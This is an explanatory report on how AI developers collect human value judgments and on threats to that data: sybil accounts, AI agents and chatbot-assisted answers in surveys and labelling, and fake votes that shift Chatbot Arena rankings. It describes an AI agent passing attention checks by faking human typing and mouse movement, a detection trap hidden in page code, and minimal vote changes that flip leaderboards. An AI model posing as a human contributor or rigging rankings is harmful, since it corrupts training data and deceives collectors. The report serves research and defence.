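# Credit, provenance and protection against fake participants when people contribute value judgments to AI

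## What are value judgments for AI, and why does it matter who gives them?

Companies that build chatbots regularly ask people which of two answers is better, which principles a model should follow, or how it should handle a request that reasonable people disagree about. The replies are value judgments, which are reports of what someone finds better, acceptable or right. No fact can confirm or refute them. The people who supply them are contributors, and the company, laboratory or volunteer project that gathers and combines them is the collector. Collectors use the judgments to train and test AI models, so a fairly small number of contributors can shape the answers that very many users receive.

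Developers rely on human judgment because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down what people want from an AI's answers as a mathematical function. Data about people's preferences has to stand in for that function. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers ask for reactions to concrete answers because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it.

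### From a comparison to a model's behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a contributor picks the better of two, which is called a pairwise comparison.

The developer then turns many such comparisons into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate chess players and sports teams. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

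P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The formula yields 73% when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1, so A might get a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Only the gap matters, so 11 and 10 would work equally well. If 73 people in 100 also prefer B to a third answer, C, then C gets a score of −1, and the formula predicts that about 88 in 100 would choose A over C, although nobody has made that comparison. The scores reflect how the group splits, not how strongly anyone feels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this as a weakness of pairwise comparisons. The gap is the same whether the 73 people slightly prefer A or find B repugnant.

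Nobody can collect comparisons for every answer a chatbot might write, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores from the text alone. The reward model scores both answers in each recorded comparison, and the training procedure computes a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the score of the answer the contributor chose minus the score of the other. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty. Halpern and colleagues list three ways the reward model then has to generalize: from the answers people saw to answers nobody has seen, from selected prompts to new ones, and from the people who happened to take part to everyone who will use the chatbot.

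In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the chatbot drifts towards degenerate text that earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

In an idealised version of this stage, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the developer favours higher-scoring answers. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give A or B before training, and A scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. With β at 5, it becomes about 148 times as likely, so a 73–27 split among contributors becomes a chatbot that gives A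 more than 99% of the time. Real training is messier, but Halpern and colleagues also conclude that errors that look minor in the scores can grow large in the chatbot's behaviour. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the comparisons and the reward models, which gives contributors (and anyone posing as one) repeated chances to influence the outcome.

### What collectors ask for, and whom they ask

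Contributors also give numerical ratings, written critiques and votes on principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered public preferences on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements. The researchers turned these preferences into a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language, and trained a model to follow it.

Written reasons played a larger part in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, explained their choice, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they differed, OpenAI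 changed some rules, postponed other changes and declined the rest. So value judgments can also change a model through the rules its developer writes, without the use of a reward model.

The way a collector combines such material determines how much one contributor's judgments count. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a dataset built from the criteria in the same study, which participants had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). To score an AI's answer against the full dataset, they weight each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it. Under this rule, one person's own criterion with a rating of +10 counts as much as a criterion that sixteen people rated at +5 on average, so the score can depend heavily on whether that one person is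 real. Hitzig and colleagues offer the score as a way to examine models and say that better ways of combining the data may exist.

Contributors fall into four groups. Paid labellers do much of the routine work. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Survey panellists, such as the participants in OpenAI's study, answer questions that a researcher has designed for a recruited sample. Volunteers contribute to projects such as Tournesol, where they compare online videos. Ordinary users also contribute, sometimes without thinking of it that way. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the company may train its models on conversations that users submit as feedback and on the chats of users who have opted in.

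It matters who answers, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a second group of 100 people compares A and B, and only 40 choose A. A collector who pools the two groups has 113 votes for A out of 200, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.26, which describes neither group. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer does well under this rule if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. The rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The collector is in effect holding an election, and Rawat objects that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors yield the preferences of that group under this rule, rather than those of society.

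The arithmetic also comes out the same if the second hundred votes come from one person with a hundred accounts.

### Why values have no answer key

A collector who pays people to label photographs of cats and dogs can catch bad work fairly easily, either by including photographs whose contents they already know or by giving the same photograph to five people and treating the odd one out as a mistake. Both checks assume that there is a right answer. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model make the same assumption and give less weight to judges who seem to choose at random or who always choose wrongly. That is sensible for ranking documents by reading difficulty, but on a question of values, a judge who is "always wrong" can only be someone who usually disagrees with the majority.

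Honest people often disagree with the majority. Hitzig and colleagues tested how well scores based on their participants' criteria predicted which of two answers a person would prefer. The scores were right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. Some of the shortfall must come from imperfect scoring, but much of it presumably comes from people disagreeing, so a collector who excluded everyone who disagreed with the crowd would exclude many sincere contributors.

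The written criteria conflict too. One prompt in the dataset is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it; under another, it should include relevant Islamic context. Both are reasonable. If requests for the religious context suddenly came from twenty accounts, the collector could not tell from the wording whether twenty people had written them or one.

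Asking the same question twice doesn't reliably show whether someone is honest either, because an honest person may well change their answer and a careful liar may repeat theirs. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book warns that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the collector frames the question.

Standard reward modelling treats disagreement as noise around a single truth, as Halpern and colleagues explain, and treats contributors as interchangeable instruments for measuring that truth. The model may therefore average away the judgments of a sincere minority, and a coordinated block of fake votes may count as a strong signal.

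Some checks still work. Many comparisons involve both values and facts. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, judge accuracy as well as helpfulness and safety, and a collector can verify the accuracy judgments. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove written criteria such as "+1" and "I like this", along with some that contradicted themselves. This catches people who ignored the instructions, but it would miss a well-written criterion that nobody sincerely holds.

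### Douceur's argument about many identities

A collector who can't mark the answers can instead check the people and make sure that each one counts only once. Douceur showed why this is hard in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data or run tasks for one another. Such networks often guard against a faulty machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this doesn't help if those machines are secretly one. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a sybil attack. He argued that without a trusted central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

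Without an authority, a system can test newcomers itself or let existing members vouch for them. To show that two identities belong to different parties, a test must demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But an attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as fifty members. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources each time and create as many identities as it likes.

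Requiring members to vouch for newcomers does not by itself keep out fake participants. If a newcomer needs three accepted members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of fakes. If members test newcomers at different times, even a single attacker with minimal resources can present a new identity to each group of three in turn, gaining 333 identities in a network of 1,000 honest members. To prevent both attacks, members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone at the same time, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members in the whole system.

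The argument also applies to surveys, with human time in place of computing power. A cheat needs twenty minutes per account to fill in a twenty-minute questionnaire, but can do this for many accounts one after another because collectors usually accept replies over days or weeks.

A company running a survey is a central authority, so strictly speaking Douceur's result doesn't apply to it. But the company rarely knows who is a distinct human being, and tends to rely on somebody who might, such as an email provider, a phone company or a panel firm. Douceur discusses systems that rely implicitly on authorities in this way (his examples include network addresses) and warns that an apparently unrelated change to the borrowed mechanism can undermine their security. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that an authority gives each party only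 one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which may be costly, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Complete protection therefore takes a lot of resources. Partial protection may still be useful, because an attacker who has to use resources on every account can create fewer of them. Sybil resistance is the degree to which a system limits what a party gains from extra accounts. Proof of personhood methods aim higher and try to show that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other.

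### Five kinds of unreliable participation

One person with many accounts is only one way a collector can end up with misleading judgments. In a survey that asks whether a chatbot should help users write one-sided political speeches, one person might open forty accounts and vote yes forty times. Someone else might pay forty verified people for the use of their accounts. A check for duplicates would not detect this second scheme, because each account belongs to a different real person. Ford (2020) makes the general point in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that any digital identity based on a person's attributes can be "lost, stolen, purchased, or misused coercively".

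A participant might also paste the question into an AI model and submit its reply without saying so, and the collector would then record it as a person's opinion. Developers also use AI judgments openly because they are cheap to produce in bulk, but this risks copying the biases of the model that makes them.

The remaining two kinds of unreliable contributor are real people answering for themselves, either carelessly or dishonestly to steer the result. Rawat warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A careless person who clicks at random pulls the result towards an even split. If 20 of the 100 people in the earlier example had clicked at random, A's expected share would have fallen from 73% to about 68%, and the gap from 1 to about 0.77. A person who misreports pulls the result in a chosen direction, for instance by rating a mild preference at +10 to raise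 the average. Someone who sincerely holds an unusual view at +10 is not unreliable, though their reply looks identical to the misreported one.

These cases can overlap, since a person with forty accounts will probably want an AI to fill in the forms, but they call for different remedies. Collectors have three relevant aims: credit, provenance and Sybil resistance. Credit means recognising or paying contributors. Provenance is a record of who gave a judgment, when, under what conditions and what the collector did to it afterwards. Sybil resistance is protection against fake participants.

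| Case | Credit | Provenance | Sybil resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with many accounts | Pays the same person many times | May reveal shared devices or matching times | Made for this case |
| A rented account | May go to someone who gave no judgment | May reveal that the account changed hands | Little help, since the owner is real and unique |
| An AI answering | Pays for a judgment nobody formed | May reveal pasted text or implausible speed | Little help if each person has one account |
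| A careless real person | Can reward care, if pay depends on it | May reveal hurried replies | No help |
| A real person who misreports | Helps only if honesty pays better | Can show a pattern, but not a motive | No help |

The aims also conflict with each other. Public credit requires a name or a lasting pseudonym, but some people will only say what they think if nobody can trace it to them. Tournesol lets volunteers keep ratings private for this reason (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021, *Tournesol*). Ford wants participants in online votes to be free from surveillance, coercion and bribery, but a provenance record that lets contributors prove how they answered also lets them prove it to someone who bought the answer. Credit in the form of money gives people a reason to open the extra accounts that sybil resistance is meant to stop.

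Strict identity checks shut out real people along with fake ones. Ford mentions stateless people and refugees who cannot prove their citizenship. Requiring a passport reduces the number of fake participants but also changes which real people take part, and both changes will affect the scores.

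## How much of the human input collected online is fake or written by AI?

The most direct evidence comes from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Researchers compared more than 700,000 submissions there with the participants' ChatGPT histories and found that about 1% contained answers from ChatGPT. In a small test on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for short online jobs, more than 80% of participants appeared to have used a chatbot. The public evidence about people who compare answers for AI companies is mostly leaked documents and interviews, which don't provide enough information to calculate a percentage.

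Part of the gap comes from counting different things. In an AI-assisted response, a person takes the survey but gets some of the answers from a chatbot. An AI agent, a program that operates a web browser on its own, may also complete the whole survey.

### What an AI agent can do in a survey

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI agent can complete a survey without failing the usual checks. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave OpenAI's o4-mini model a prompt of about 500 words and an invented person to play, with an age, income, education and home state. A program read each page of the survey, sent the model the questions and its earlier answers, and entered the replies. To look human, the program paused for as long as that person would need to read the page, moved the mouse, and typed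 letter by letter with typos and corrections.

Researchers catch inattentive participants with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. Westwood ran 20 such checks 300 times each, and the agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Researchers can also try to expose AI by asking for something a chatbot can do but most people can't, such as writing a program in the old programming language FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of these requests. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

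The agent did have weaknesses. It knew 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. It also never agreed with two items on a questionnaire about appetite for social chaos, and Westwood suspects the model's safety training prevented it from doing so. If so, value judgments written by AI will tend to leave out views that developers train their models to avoid, even when some real people hold them.

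The agent was also easy to steer. With no special instructions, it named China as America's main military rival in 86% of runs. When Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, the share fell to 12%.

None of this shows how often anyone sends an agent to a real survey, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of that. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the paper runs together three kinds of AI use:

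- a person who takes a survey and uses a chatbot to help with the answers
- an agent that completes a survey after somebody gives it the link
- an agent that keeps up an account on a survey platform and takes surveys there without human involvement

Westwood's experiment shows only that an agent given a survey link can do well. To last on a platform such as Prolific, it would also need a believable account history and have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues add that other researchers can't reproduce the results because Westwood has not released the code.

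Two of the five people who wrote the reply have declared ties to Prolific: Andrew Gordon works there and David Rothschild used to advise the company. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. The distinction still seems right, and Westwood partly concedes it, noting in the paper that an attacker would have to create false accounts and then be lucky enough to receive the survey. The two sides are closer on remedies. Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify real participants already exists and only the will to use it is missing.

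Another objection, raised by Gordon in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, is that Westwood never gave the same questions to real people, who are often inconsistent, and so could not show that the agent resembled them. This matters for judging whether a good detector could tell the agent from real people, but it matters less to a collector whose only defence is a few attention checks.

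### Looking for agents on real platforms

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a comparison that Prolific ran itself. The company gave the same survey to 125 people and to five AI agents, which completed it 25 times each. Four of the agents were commercial, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. The survey contained seven kinds of check.

| Check | AI-completed surveys caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
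|---|---|---|
| Prolific's tool for spotting automated browsers | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions that confuse AI models | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that most people can't answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

The perfect score in the first row is less conclusive than it looks. A tool that wrongly flagged 1 human in 100 would still clear all 125 more than a quarter of the time. The agent built to avoid detection took the survey only 25 times, so the tool could be missing as many as 11% of such attempts (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval) and still have caught all 25 by luck. Prolific also chose people with its highest approval ratings, who probably behave more predictably than the average participant.

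The company then used the tool to look for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, in a study by Gordon and colleagues titled *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. The tool flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. A very small rate of false alarms could account for that 1%, so the true figure on most platforms may be close to zero, at least for agents the tool can recognise.

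Even the MTurk responses may not have come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the researchers tried on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Gordon's conclusion that the flagged responses probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. But a detector that caught crude bots and missed good agents would give the same result. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific, which funded the study, has a financial stake in the outcome, and that outsiders can't verify the result because the company hasn't given them access to the tool.

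Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in the preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They built a series of tests that separated people from three AI agents, then gave the tests to participants on seven platforms. The share who failed ranged from 6% on one platform to 41% on another, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If people online fail at that same rate and every agent fails, then agents made up about 4% to 40% of participants, depending on the platform.

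The first of those assumptions is doubtful. People probably pay more attention when they take a test in front of a researcher than when they rush through a paid survey at home, so careless humans may account for some of the failures. Psychologists have also disagreed about this. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed less than 3% of the responses in its sample to humans. Later papers concluded that most of the bad answers had come from people. But carelessness doesn't obviously explain 41%, and until both groups run their tests on the same participants, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the platforms.

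If AI agents rarely take surveys, the usual explanation is that they aren't worth the trouble. Surveys pay little, a good agent takes skill to build, and a platform that catches one will close the account and keep the earnings. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, argue that these deterrents are weakening. They ran nine agents 40 times each on a survey that 3,242 people had already taken. Three of the agents combined a free AI model with a free browser extension and ran on a single powerful PC, so their only running cost was electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, compared with the £0.75 paid to each human participant.

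The free agents held up well against the commercial ones. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine:

- Logging attempts to paste text caught two commercial agents every time and none of the others.
- An instruction that the researchers had hidden in the code of the page caught the free agents every time, but none of the four fully commercial ones.
- Cloudflare, a widely used service for blocking automated traffic, caught nothing.
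- reCAPTCHA caught the free agents in only 8–30% of runs.

The last figure is very different from the 96% in Prolific's test, partly because the two teams used different cut-offs. reCAPTCHA gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1. Prolific flagged anyone below 0.9, while Rilla and colleagues flagged scores of 0.5 or less. A higher cut-off flags more AI agents but also more real people, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

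Rilla and colleagues ran their agents in January and February 2026, using models that newer ones have since surpassed, and did not try to tune the agents to pass the checks. Someone trying to cheat today could presumably do better, but they would still need accounts, and the study did not estimate what those would cost.

### How often people ask a chatbot

Most estimates of AI-assisted answers rely on what participants admit or on how their text looks. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead looked at what people had typed into ChatGPT while taking part in studies. They asked 767 Prolific workers who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to another project to share their Prolific records too, and got usable records from 408. Those 408 people had made 712,930 submissions, about 1,750 each, to more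 than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

The researchers then compared when workers messaged ChatGPT with when they took each study. In 12,564 submissions (1.76%), the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing the study. Some of these messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used an AI model to read each exchange and classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for. The model classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval: 0.72–1.32%), as containing such help. The lead author labelled 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand, and 88 of those labels matched the model's.

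Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. Twenty-one people, or 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of over 200 each. Without them, the overall rate would fall to 0.4%. The researchers found no increase over the three years, although chatbots improved greatly in that time.

Workers lost almost no pay for using AI, even when it was cheating. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the rest. In 60 of the assisted submissions that came up for a payment decision, the ChatGPT conversation contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. Because researchers approve practically everything, approval doesn't mean that they had looked at the answers and found them good.

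People evidently use AI to answer subjective questions as well as questions that have a correct answer, which is a concern for anyone who collects value judgments. About 55% of the assisted submissions contained AI content in response to a subjective or personal question, such as one about attitudes, preferences or evaluations. About 52% contained it in response to a question of knowledge or reasoning, and some submissions contained both.

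The 1% figure could be too low because it leaves out other AI services, which 76.5% of the workers used more than once a month. It could be too high because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with only 63% of Prolific workers in a companion survey. The researchers also could not see whether a worker submitted what ChatGPT had suggested or, in most cases, whether the study allowed AI.

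My guess would be the obvious worry for any reader too: people with something to hide don't hand over their chat histories.

The researchers can partly answer this, because their invitation didn't mention the earlier donation and the people who shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined. But that comparison covers only the second request. About three quarters of the people who qualified for the original project never donated a history, and someone running five accounts would have had good reason not to. The method also can't detect agents, since it only records real people chatting with ChatGPT.

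In the companion survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those who answered a direct question said they had used AI on a study at some point. The other participants read lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to say whether they had used AI. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts implies that it was true of about 14%. Both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories. The 408 workers were regular ChatGPT users with long records on Prolific, which explains some of the difference, but some people in the survey had probably forgotten or preferred not to say.

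### Why one survey finds 8% and another 84%

The platform makes an enormous difference. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, put the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied, pasted and typed. They suspected a participant of using a chatbot if the person met any of three conditions:

- They copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
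- They pasted something for every open question.
- They admitted to using AI.

This applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

Each group had only about 50 people, so the 8% is four people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Even so, the difference from MTurk is too large to be explained by sampling error. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together or even been the same person.

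The amount of AI use also depends on the task. Xu and Malkin's survey included several open questions, which participants can easily answer by pasting in AI text, while Sehgal and colleagues counted studies of every kind. Xu and Malkin cite earlier work that estimated chatbot use at 33–46% among MTurk workers who had to summarise a text, which chatbots do quickly and well. Asking participants not to use AI seems to work better on some tasks than others. Xu and Malkin asked a group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of doing so, but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of workers ignored such a request.

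Estimates also depend on the method of detection. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. That figure is at best an upper bound on AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word or move a sentence. Self-reports can undercount AI use. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, including those whose pasting had revealed it.

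Reading the answers isn't a much more reliable way for researchers to detect AI. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024), people could tell whether a human or an AI had written an answer 76% of the time. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of the style or because the worker had finished unusually fast. Speed may be a poor clue. The suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance.

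Automatic detection works best when people cheat with the least effort. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tests detectors on three real surveys. The detectors could recognise answers that an AI had written from scratch and some that it had revised, but they did little better than guessing when an agent completed a survey in the role of a particular person. Combining four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. A score of 0.75 means that, given one AI respondent and one human, the detector would rank the AI as more suspicious three times out of four.

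This seems to conflict with Rilla and colleagues, who found that written answers distinguished agents from humans better than timing or ratings did. But they measured the distance between the average agent and the average human. Two groups can differ clearly on average even when many of their members are impossible to tell apart. A collector deciding whether to pay a particular participant has to judge that individual, which is harder.

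### Spam and chatbots in paid labelling

AI companies have had the same trouble with the workers they pay to train their models. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, describes an *Inc.* magazine investigation of Scale AI, which supplies human labelling to AI developers. *Inc.* obtained internal documents about a Scale programme meant to provide Google with experts in various fields. According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

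Former contractors told *Inc.* that many of the spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. One said that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to their team. Scale says that the story is full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents show a lot of bad work coming in, but not how much of it Google received or used.

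Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that companies supplying workers to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using chatbots. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it removes anyone it catches.

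The documents also show that some contractors review the work of others, looking for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions call AI detectors unreliable, forbid their use and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern. Reviewers must not explain their suspicions to the worker, since this would teach people what to hide. In 2023–24, however, Scale had advised its supervisors to run submissions through a detector called ZeroGPT.

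The number of dismissals is a poor guide to how common the practice is, because a strict company that catches everyone could report the same total as a lax one that catches a tenth of a much larger number. Reviewers relying on their clues would also miss a fourth contractor Cox interviewed, who had worked for various AI companies. This contractor used no AI but sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training.

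### What the estimates imply for preference data

Pairwise comparisons are particularly easy to hand over to a chatbot undetected, because the contributor only clicks on A or B and leaves no writing to examine. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers. Prolific's tool for catching people who consult a chatbot covers only open-ended questions. Its newer tool covers every type of question, but it looks for automated browsers, and a person who follows a chatbot's recommendation is still clicking in an ordinary browser. Collectors who also ask for written reasons, as OpenAI did in its study of public preferences, have at least some text to examine.

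The 1% figure can't be applied directly to paid labelling, where the true rate could plausibly be several times higher, or lower. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing long chatbot answers for hours is tedious and, for expert work, fairly well paid. But labelling companies employ reviewers, which most survey researchers don't, and this may reduce the rate.

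The damage also depends on what the chatbot chooses. Unlike people who click at random, people who consult the same model will tend to make the same choices, so their errors add up. In Xu and Malkin's study, the written answers of suspected chatbot users resembled one another more than other people's did. The suspected users also gave significantly different answers to six of the nine multiple-choice questions about opinions and experience. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules on data. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether these differences came from the chatbot or from careless clicking. The suspected users did worse on a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, which suggests that at least some of them clicked without reading.

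The concentration of heavy AI use among a few workers is probably the most useful finding for a collector. If 5% of workers rely heavily on AI, as in Sehgal and colleagues' data, a team of 20 labellers picked at random has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and that person may supply thousands of comparisons. No single judgment would reveal their AI use, but a collector who can link each judgment to the account that made it could compare a worker's choices over several weeks with those of a popular chatbot, and look more closely at the few who almost never disagree with it.

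## How few fake votes does it take to change the result?

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers, and 520 choose A while 480 choose B. Adding 41 fake votes for B reverses the result, to 521–520. If the real votes had split 730–270, reversing the result would have taken 461 fake votes.

| Honest result (A–B) | Fake votes to add | Existing votes to flip |
|---|---|---|
| 520–480 | 41 | 21 |
| 730–270 | 461 | 231 |
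| 52,000–48,000 | 4,001 | 2,001 |

Fake accounts can only add votes or, where the collector pays for a fixed number of judgments, take the place of honest contributors. They can't switch other people's votes from A to B, which would take about half as many votes as adding new ones because each switch changes the difference by two. When the result is close, taking someone's place is barely more effective than adding a vote, because nearly half of the people displaced would have chosen B anyway.

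The last row has the same 52–48 split as the first, but an attacker needs about a hundred times as many fake votes to change the result. The number needed therefore depends on the number of honest votes as well as the margin. Attackers also have to cast more votes if they can't choose which question to vote on. If a collector assigns 50 questions at random, an attacker has to give about 2,050 answers to place 41 votes on the question they care about.

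A 520–480 result is uncertain even without an attack. If the public were evenly split, a random sample of 1,000 people would produce a lead at least this large about one time in five. So the results that take the fewest fake votes to change are often ones that a second honest sample might have reversed. Unlike chance, which can favor either side, an attacker favors the same side every time.

### Changing first place on a leaderboard

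Most of the research on fake votes concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that developers also use to train reward models. A high rank is good publicity, and people can also make money by predicting it. According to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket run monthly betting markets on which company has the top model.

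In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the ones that most affected the ranking. Removing two of them changed which model came first. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that flipping three votes or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first in the same data. Even 30 random changes had almost no effect on the overall ranking. Across their seven datasets, moving one model far enough ahead of another that their margins of error didn't overlap took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping their positions.

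A smaller dataset called MT-bench held up much better. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change first place. They suggest it was more robust because experts judged the answers and the questions were carefully designed. It probably also helps that MT-bench compares only six models, so each pair has over 200 votes on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the Chatbot Arena data, which covers 64 models.

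These are worst cases, because the researchers had the complete data and could pick out the most influential votes in hindsight. A real attacker has to vote on whichever models the site shows, without knowing their names.

### Two simulations of a realistic attack

In January 2025, two teams published simulations of such an attack using about 1.7 million past votes from the site. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025; a different Huang) found that hiding the models' names gives little protection, since a simple program can recognise a chosen model by its word use about 95% of the time. Their simulated attacker waited for the target model to appear, then voted for or against it.

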